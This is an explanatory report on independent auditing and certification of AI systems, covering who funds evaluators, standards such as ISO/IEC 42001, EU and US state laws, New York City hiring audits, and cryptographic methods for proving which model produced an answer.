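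*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model for AI. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and the first TÜV grew out of it. The TÜV bodies have a long record of useful work, but one of them also certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

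PIP, a breast implant maker, secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. EU law required the company to have its quality system certified, and it hired TÜV Rheinland to do this. TÜV's auditors visited eight times in ten years and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial gel. The auditors didn't test the implants or check PIP's purchase records, which could have shown that it was buying too little approved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

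The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the old rules did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence of a problem. A French appeal court nonetheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Under the EU's newer rules, manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but certifiers must visit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples.

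Boeing paid some of the people who examined its 737 MAX, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the approval work on its behalf. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful and allowed it to act at low speeds, but key FAA staff did not fully know about these changes when they assessed the risk. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

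Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, gave the agency a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf, and prohibited managers from pressuring those employees. The FAA still delegates much of the certification work.

Money doesn't fully explain either failure, because PIP deceived its certifier and the FAA had no fees to lose. But a certifier that hopes to keep a client has little reason to make unannounced inspections or ask for the invoices, and an employee who approves her own company's design has to keep working with the people who want it approved. The reforms made it harder to hide things from the examiner but left most of these incentives in place.

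### Who funds the evaluators of AI

AI evaluators have tried to avoid the problem in different ways. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. It refuses payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Transluce also relies on donations and is running its OpenAI pilot without a fee. Apollo Research started with philanthropic money, some of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo.

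Refusing fees removes the most obvious temptation, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Donors could replace the computing credits with cash if a developer withdrew them, but nobody else can provide access to OpenAI's unreleased models or Anthropic's internal records. A developer that disliked a report could give the evaluator less time or fewer documents for the next one, without explaining why.

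This doesn't seem to have made METR timid, and Anthropic widened METR's access even after the critical review in May. Perhaps Anthropic saw that praise from a known critic is more credible. But one good experience with one company is a weak guarantee, especially for smaller evaluators, which developers could more easily do without.

Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing the value of the credits they receive and budgeting so that they could operate without them. A legal right to access would do more, because access that developers have to grant is much less useful as a reward. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the EU's code of practice already expects developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access.

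People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had come from evaluators, Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak from the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators benefit from hiring people who have trained models at a large company, because they know what can go wrong there. But Kahn reports that developers often tempt qualified auditors away with lucrative offers, and an evaluator who hopes for such an offer may avoid offending a potential employer.

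Former employees may also still own shares in the company they are examining. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave a company often can't sell their shares for some time. An evaluator should at least keep former employees off studies of that company until they have sold. A waiting period before staff can join a developer they have evaluated would help too, but a long one could make it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts.

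### Levies, lotteries, insurers and donors

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05 per cent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. AVERI, the institute founded by Miles Brundage to promote AI audits, has budgeted $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, a $50 million contribution could support about 100 people for a year.

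If a pooled fund paid the assessors, none of them would have to please a particular developer. But contributions would be voluntary, so the largest contributors could threaten to leave if they all disliked a strict assessor. Competitors that pool money may also run into antitrust law. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money and an independent non-profit to run the fund. The non-profit should ease both problems, but only a compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave. The formula for contributions also needs work, because it is based on capital spending, and a developer that rents its computers has much less of that than one that builds its own data centres.

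Random assignment of auditors has the best experimental support, at least as part of a package of reforms. It would be harder to use for AI, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a leading model and their skills differ. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same measurements. A lottery for AI could assign Goodfire's interpretability researchers to judge the risk of biological weapons, which is outside their expertise. Evaluators also need months to learn how a company works, and companies will worry about showing secrets to a randomly chosen evaluator.

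A more limited lottery could still work. An outside body could list the evaluators qualified for a particular question, pick one at random, and keep it for two or three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client.

Insurers have a stake in honest audits because they pay if an insured system causes a loss. According to Kahn, they might require audits before covering AI developers or businesses that depend on AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest lower premiums for developers that pass credible audits. The boiler association also combined inspection with insurance.

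An insurer mainly cares about losses it has to cover. If a policy pays at most $50 million and an accident causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer pays for half a per cent of it. It also has little reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim, such as when a hiring system unfairly rejects an applicant who can't prove it. AI failures may affect many customers at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would need strong liability laws to support it.

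Philanthropy is the simplest arrangement and already pays for much of the work, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small for a system that has to grow with the industry. Donors also have their own interests. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of AI companies and an AI insurance company, which told Brundage that audits would help check compliance with the standards it writes. AVERI doesn't conduct audits itself, so the conflict is milder than it would be for an evaluator. Donors who worry about AI may also prefer evaluators that find danger, so an evaluator could feel pressure to report alarming results, much as auditors paid by the companies they audit feel pressure to be reassuring.

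A better payment arrangement won't fix an audit that covers the wrong questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a New York City law on hiring tools that seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

Whoever pays the certifier, a funder or regulator could start with repeat checks, which don't require dozens of interchangeable evaluators. It would pay a second team to redo a random fifth of the first team's tests and publish how often the results agreed. For the certifier in the example, with £500,000 in future fees to lose, leniency becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 10 per cent. A one-in-five chance of a repeat check would be enough if the second team catches the mistake more than half the time and has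 no fees of its own to protect.

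## What standards, accreditation and law add

If a second team repeats a fifth of the triage tool's tests and gets a different result, the first team may have been lenient, or the two teams may disagree about which patients count as urgent. Nobody can tell which unless both teams used the same written criteria. An expert's opinion must therefore be based on a shared standard before people who don't know the expert can rely on it as a certificate.

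They also need some sign that the certifier can apply the standard, which accreditation is meant to provide. If the law requires the examination, a missing certificate is informative, which it seldom is under a voluntary scheme. Penalties for false statements give developers and certifiers a reason to be truthful. TRUSTe, the seller of privacy seals, faced such a penalty after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it promised. It settled for $200,000, about what 25 websites would have paid for a year's certification at its top rate.

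Few AI schemes combined all of these at the end of 2026, and the best-known AI certificate doesn't cover model safety.

### A certificate for the company's management

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. To be certified, a company must decide which activities the system covers, assess the risks and the likely effects on people, choose safeguards, and put named people in charge of them. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 safeguards, and the company must justify any it leaves out. The certifier's auditors first read the documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors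 visit every year.

The standard sets no maximum miss rate for a triage tool and doesn't list what a chatbot must refuse to do. The company sets its own risk criteria, so one developer could tolerate a miss rate of 1 per cent and another 10 per cent, and both could be certified. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate from Schellman, a certifier accredited and overseen by ANAB. This is a proper third-party certificate, but it provides very little evidence about whether Claude would help someone make a weapon. The audit also resembles those that Michael Power called rituals.

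ISO/IEC 42001 certification can be defended on the grounds that well-run companies build better systems, which is plausible but has little evidence behind it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that covers both the development process and the results, and tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They rely on the same premise about good processes, and acknowledge that testing it rigorously would take long-term studies across several fields. They also class ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use internally. For a hospital, the certificate is probably most useful as a sign that the supplier has someone responsible for handling complaints and errors.

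ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It specifies what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. Accreditation bodies can hold certifiers to it, which should keep out firms that know office procedures but have no experience with AI. Meeting the standard doesn't qualify an auditor to test whether a model can help with a biological attack, and Kim and colleagues describe standard training and accreditation for AI auditors in general as only beginning.

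### Four levels of assurance

An AI system can be called "audited" whether auditors spent a week with a public model or several months inside the company. In the paper that set out AVERI's plans for the field, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such cases.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
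|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Company-wide conclusions with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
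| AAL-4 | Enough to test the company's account without trusting it | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The case of PIP, the breast implant maker, shows why the assurance level matters, because a clean result from its auditors was reliable only if PIP was honest with them. By this scale, every AI audit possible in January 2026 also relied to some extent on the company's honesty. METR has since had employee-level access at Anthropic, however, which looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

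A level describes how confident people can be in an audit's finding, not how safe the developer is. One company could fail badly at AAL-4, while another could pass at AAL-1 because the auditor saw so little. People used to hotel star ratings may well read "AAL-2" as a rating of the company, so a public label would have to state the finding alongside the level.

The levels have no legal force. Brundage and colleagues propose giving them some by having governments require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards.

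### What the EU requires before sale

The European Union comes closest to combining a standard, a recognised certifier, a duty and a penalty. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of *high-risk* systems to show, before selling them, that the systems meet rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. This step is called *conformity assessment*, and developers of many high-risk systems may do it themselves.

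- **Self-assessment.** Developers may check their own systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. They keep technical documents, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark.
- **Biometric systems.** A developer may assess its own system for recognising faces, for instance, if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. If it hasn't, or if those standards don't exist yet, it needs an outside examination. This usually comes from a *notified body*, a certifier that a national authority has approved, but public regulators do the job for police and immigration systems.
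- **AI in regulated products.** AI in products such as medical devices and lifts goes through the examination that already applies to the product, with the AI rules added to it.

The triage tool falls under two of these headings. The Act lets developers assess emergency triage tools themselves, but EU medical-device law requires a notified body for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment, so the tool would probably get an outside examination anyway. A tool that rejects job applicants would not get one, which is odd because hiring mistakes are harder to discover later. A notified body would at least look for them in the test data.

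The CE mark could mislead buyers. A hiring tool that only its developer has checked gets the same letters as a device that a notified body has examined. The visible difference is the notified body's four-digit number, which few people know to look for. In the experiment by Blösser and Weihrauch, people approved of companies that certified themselves nearly as much as of commercial certifiers, so many buyers may not object even if they know what the number means.

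The fines for false statements are large, at least on paper. A developer that gives a notified body or regulator incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The maximum for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 3 per cent. In both cases the higher figure applies, except for small companies.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were not yet binding in December 2026. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready, so the EU delayed them by passing an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ISO/IEC 42001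 certificate is not a substitute, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of the EU's official standards and certification creates no presumption that the holder complies with the Act.

### What the EU code asks of external evaluators

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code calls for qualified, independent external evaluators to test each of the most capable models for severe risks, in addition to the developer's own tests.

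It allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A developer can also skip it after searching early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finding none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators exist, but developers set the terms of access, which affect how many evaluators are willing to apply.

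The developer chooses the evaluator, and no accreditation body has to approve the evaluator. Evaluators' reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary of the developer's own account, without the sensitive parts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying rules, but patients and other users still have to rely on it to act on the reports.

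### Illinois, California and the White House accord

In 2026, American states went beyond asking AI developers to publish safety plans and began to address who checks those plans. On 6 July, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. It covers developers that build the most capable models and have yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

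The auditor's job is narrower than judging whether an AI system is safe. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the audit tests compliance with the part of the law about *frontier AI frameworks*, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor has to report whether the developer complied and recommend improvements. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists topics that every framework must address, including cybersecurity, outside evaluation and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer therefore has to cover every listed topic, but it still writes its own commitments. If it loosens them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, the next audit gets easier to pass.

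The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* adds that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send them to the state. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. For the largest companies it would be negligible, so the published report will probably influence them more than the fine.

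California chose to regulate the auditors through what is in effect an accreditation scheme. SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider the auditors' technical staff and their independence from the companies they assess, and set up procedures for suspending them over misrepresentation or poor records.

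Under the same text, no developer has to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its system. That would have given developers strong reasons both to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. The final law probably attracts fewer developers but does less damage if the certificates turn out to be bad.

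The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, anyone who sells or conducts audits of companies' AI controls for compliance with California law must be registered. Auditors must disclose the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must also follow conflict-of-interest rules and keep their evidence for ten years. They must report anything they couldn't assess and any important gaps in access, which is close to what Transluce negotiated for itself at OpenAI. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

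Registering is easier than earning accreditation. An auditor supplies its name, its methods and a description of up to 500 words, and the state must say prominently that a listing is not an endorsement. A developer could still advertise its "state-registered auditor", and many readers would take this as state approval.

The White House accord of 29 September asks for less than any of these laws. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

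1. Each company monitors its models during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Readers also can't tell from its text whether the narrowest of OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators satisfies it.

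| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | A third party the developer hires | A designated organisation, if a developer chooses to use one | A registered auditor | An external auditor or evaluator the company works with |
| Who approves the auditor | No approval step in the law's official summary | A state agency | Nobody; the state keeps a register | Nobody |
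| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The organisation's yearly report on its methods and funding, with redactions explained | Information about the auditor, but not the audit | Nothing required |
| If the developer fails | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No penalty | No penalty | The board committee should see that it is fixed |
| If the auditor fails | No specific penalty in the official summary | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | No provision |
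| Position in December 2026 | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 | Signed; register due by January 2029 | Signed; voluntary |

Illinois requires audits but has no approved auditors. An Illinois developer could hire an organisation designated by California, which is preparing to approve auditors although it does not require audits. But the first Illinois audits are due just as California finishes its criteria, and a year before its register opens.

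The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's concession that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force created on 4 October was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, or about the beginning of February 2027. Until then, a company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit might have more to fear from the ordinary law against deceiving consumers, which was used against TRUSTe, than from the accord.

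### New York City's hiring audits

None of the new American audit duties had taken effect by December 2026, but New York City had already tried compulsory published audits on a smaller scale. The city began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under this law, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

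The audit consists mostly of comparing groups' selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The *impact ratio* for women is their selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, or 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The auditor does the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it published the number, although it might have to explain the number in a discrimination lawsuit. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks good employees.

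For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

About 95 per cent of the employers had no audit on their websites, but the researchers couldn't conclude that they were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool counts only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion can reasonably decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer without a posted audit could therefore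 have no such tool, have a tool outside the law, or be ignoring the law, and researchers can't tell which from its website. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

The same discretion makes the published audits less informative. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with bad results also had an incentive to decide that the law didn't cover them. In a hypothetical example, 100 employers audit their tools, and 60 get a ratio above 0.8. If 20 of those 60 publish their audits, but only one of the other 40 does, then 20 of the 21 published audits look good. Even if every audit was accurate, applicants would see good results in 95 per cent of the published audits, compared with 60 per cent of all audits.

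Fines of $500 to $1,500 might have deterred this, because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation and a year of it could cost an employer over half a million dollars. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received two complaints about these tools in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline never reached the right place. The department had found one problem among 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

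Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because applicants usually learn from the notice that software scored them. If an employer illegally omits the notice, the applicants most likely to complain usually won't know they have a reason to. The law's narrow scope, which the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised, was only part of the problem. Even a wider law would have needed someone to check whether employers were complying.

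Later laws handle the question of scope with mixed success. Illinois uses revenue and computing power, which outsiders can at least estimate. The EU's AI Act lets a developer decide that its system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the developer has to write down its reasons and show them to regulators who ask. New York City could go further and make every large employer file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a short description of any software that scores applicants. An employer that used a covered tool and wanted to avoid the audit would then have to sign a false statement, and the city could check a random sample of the statements each year.

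## Tying the certificate to the system in use

The certificate for the triage tool covers version 3.2, used on adults, with a nurse reviewing each result. A year later, the developer may have retrained the model, instructed it to assign the top urgency level less often, or connected it to patients' old records. Any of these changes could make the tool miss more emergencies while the nurse still saw the same product name on the screen.

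Even a customer who looks for changes may not find them. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking which model a coding service really runs, notes that the provider controls the weights, the hidden instructions, the reasoning mode, how the model picks words and the precision of its arithmetic. The customer sees only the answers. A provider can therefore quietly serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) warns.

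Honest updates can also make an audit result out of date. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, reports that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. One task can't show that the model had got worse overall, but anyone who relied on the March figure in June would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on that task.

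### Records, expiry dates and planned changes

The simplest remedy is for the developer to record which weights, instructions, connected tools and safeguards were in use on each date, and for the certificate to refer to one entry in this record. The certifier then needs a rule about which changes invalidate the certificate. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. It also limits certificates from notified bodies to four or five years, depending on the kind of system.

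An expiry date does little about updates, since a developer can ship version 3.3 the week after the audit. It is more useful when the tool stays the same but the world slowly changes, for example when the local population ages or a new illness spreads that didn't appear in the test visits.

Incident reports can catch such changes earlier if somebody counts the mistakes. At a hospital with 60,000 adult emergency visits a year, 5 per cent of them urgent, a tool that misses 3 per cent of urgent patients would miss seven or eight a month. If the miss rate doubled, it would miss about 15. At the original rate, chance would produce 15 or more misses in only about one month in a hundred. A hospital that follows up its patients could therefore notice the change within a month or two, but it could not expect to notice a failure that happens once in a million uses that quickly. EU law will also require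 developers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, but this helps only after someone has connected the harm to the tool.

Repeating the whole audit after every update would discourage useful fixes. A law that Congress passed in December 2022 offers an alternative for medical devices by letting the US regulator, the FDA, approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

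A plan for the triage tool might allow retraining every three months on new adult visits, provided each new version misses at most 3 per cent of urgent patients in a fresh sample. Extending the tool to children would need a new application, because it would change what the tool is for.

If the plan only required each version's miss rate to be no more than half a percentage point higher than the last version's, ten updates could raise it from 3 per cent to 8 without breaking any rule. Reusing the same test visits would also be a mistake, because the developer would gradually learn which changes improve the score on those visits. The developer normally runs these tests itself, so the public has to trust it to follow the plan and install the version that passed.

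### A signed result from a protected processor

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a scheme around *hardware attestation*, a signed statement by a processor about which program and data it ran. The scheme also relies on *hashes*, the digital fingerprints from the public audit described earlier. For the triage tool, the scheme would work like this:

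1. The developer publishes the hash of version 3.2. The certifier publishes the hashes of its test program and of the 4,000 test visits.
2. A processor starts up a protected area that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip signs a description of the software running there, using a secret key that nobody can extract. The developer and the certifier check the signature with the chipmaker's public key, so they know what software will receive their files.
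3. Both send their files in encrypted form. The developer never sees the test visits, and the certifier never sees the weights.
4. The processor runs the test and signs the result, for example that the model with this hash missed 6 of 200 urgent patients in these visits. The signed result goes into a public log that nobody can secretly edit.
5. At the hospital, another protected processor loads the tool and computes its hash. If the hash differs from the one in the log, the tool doesn't start. If it matches, the processor signs each rating together with the patient's data, the model's hash and the test result, and the hospital's software checks the signature.

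If the developer swaps in version 3.3, the hash changes and the check fails. It would also fail after a harmless fix, so the log also needs the hashes of updates that have passed the tests in an approved plan. Tests that assess a model only from its answers have a similar problem. According to *CertClaim*, existing ones either wrongly flag honest providers after authorised changes or miss altered copies of the model. It proposes listing the authorised configurations in advance and checking whether any one of them explains all the evidence.

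The hash must also cover more than the weights, because a developer could tell the tool to use the top level of urgency sparingly without changing any weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes also attesting to the serving code and the rules for choosing and filtering words, and keeping a signed log of every change to them.

Schnabl and colleagues tried their scheme on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, using protected processors in Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks of knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The protected version produced 1.84 *tokens* (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of the extra cost came from using a general-purpose processor instead of a graphics processor, while the protection itself roughly doubled the price.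 They expect the overhead to be as low as fivefold on protected graphics processors.

To fit the model into memory, they also had to compress it. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9 per cent, though the two set-ups differed in other ways. Their scheme would let a developer certify the compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. This is a weak point, because knowing how someone made the compressed model doesn't establish that the two behave alike. A hospital should ask for a certificate for the version it will use.

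Everyone in the scheme also has to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected processors. The test could run on chips from several makers, so that faking a result would require compromising all of them. But then a single compromised chip could leak the weights or the test data.

### Proof without trusting the chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights or relying on a chipmaker.

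Running a neural network means doing a long list of multiplications and additions. The developer records every intermediate number, turns the list into a polynomial, and publishes a fingerprint of it. The rules of arithmetic become an equation between two polynomials, which are identical if every step is right. If any step is wrong, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. A checker therefore compares the two sides at one random point. If *d* is a trillion and the checker picks from 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false record has less than a one in 10²⁵ chance of passing.

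The developer must commit to its numbers before learning which point the checker will pick, just as it had to post its fingerprint in the public audit before anyone rolled the dice. In practice, a formula derives the point from the fingerprint, so the checker doesn't have to ask questions live and anyone can check the proof later. Random masking keeps the checks from revealing the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs require a great deal of extra computing. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), a proof for a very small image classifier took three seconds, but a proof of one step of text generation by a model with only 250,000 weights took 46 minutes. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions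 of weights.

That judgement was out of date by November, when Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor. An earlier system had needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In the same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that proves whole replies from models with about 30 billion weights.

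| | Model | What the proof covers | Time to make it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 weights | One step of text generation | 2,781 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | 400 billion weights | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over many requests | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion weights | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

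FlashProve needed 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software running the same model. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but his baseline was his own serving software, so these figures can't show which system is more efficient. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 would reveal a secret model's weights. He intends Sable for openly published models.

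### Proving some answers instead of all of them

This much overhead is tolerable for an audit. If each of the 4,000 test visits took 1,000 tokens, FlashProve could prove the whole test in about ten hours on one graphics processor. But proving every answer in daily use would take more than 100 of these processors running around the clock if the system handled a million requests of that length a day.

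South and colleagues suggest proving answers only on request. The tool answers immediately, the developer keeps a record, and a hospital can later demand a proof for any answer it chooses. If the developer had secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of requests, 300 random challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, those 300 proofs would cost about $19, and a larger sample would still be cheap. The check works only if the developer doesn't know in advance which answers the hospital will pick.

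*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that reduces the work of verifying each answer by checking only one path through the network, which is less conclusive than checking all of it. The developer's share of the work takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system on a model with 7 billion weights.

The best method depends on the use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends checking only a sample of answers when a system must handle many requests quickly, and using protected processors when people are willing to trust the hardware. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others must be able to recheck.

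FlashProve and Sable both work with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that can vary with the hardware and with how many requests it handles at once. The same model may therefore not give exactly the same answer twice. The whole-number version behaves a little differently from the ordinary one. Solberg found that the two agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions, though some of his whole-number models scored within two percentage points of the ordinary ones on standard tests. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when the FlashProve team scored 192 replies generated in the ordinary way, none matched the whole-number model's first choice throughout. An honest developer that served the ordinary model could fail a strict challenge, so it would have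 to both certify and serve the whole-number version.

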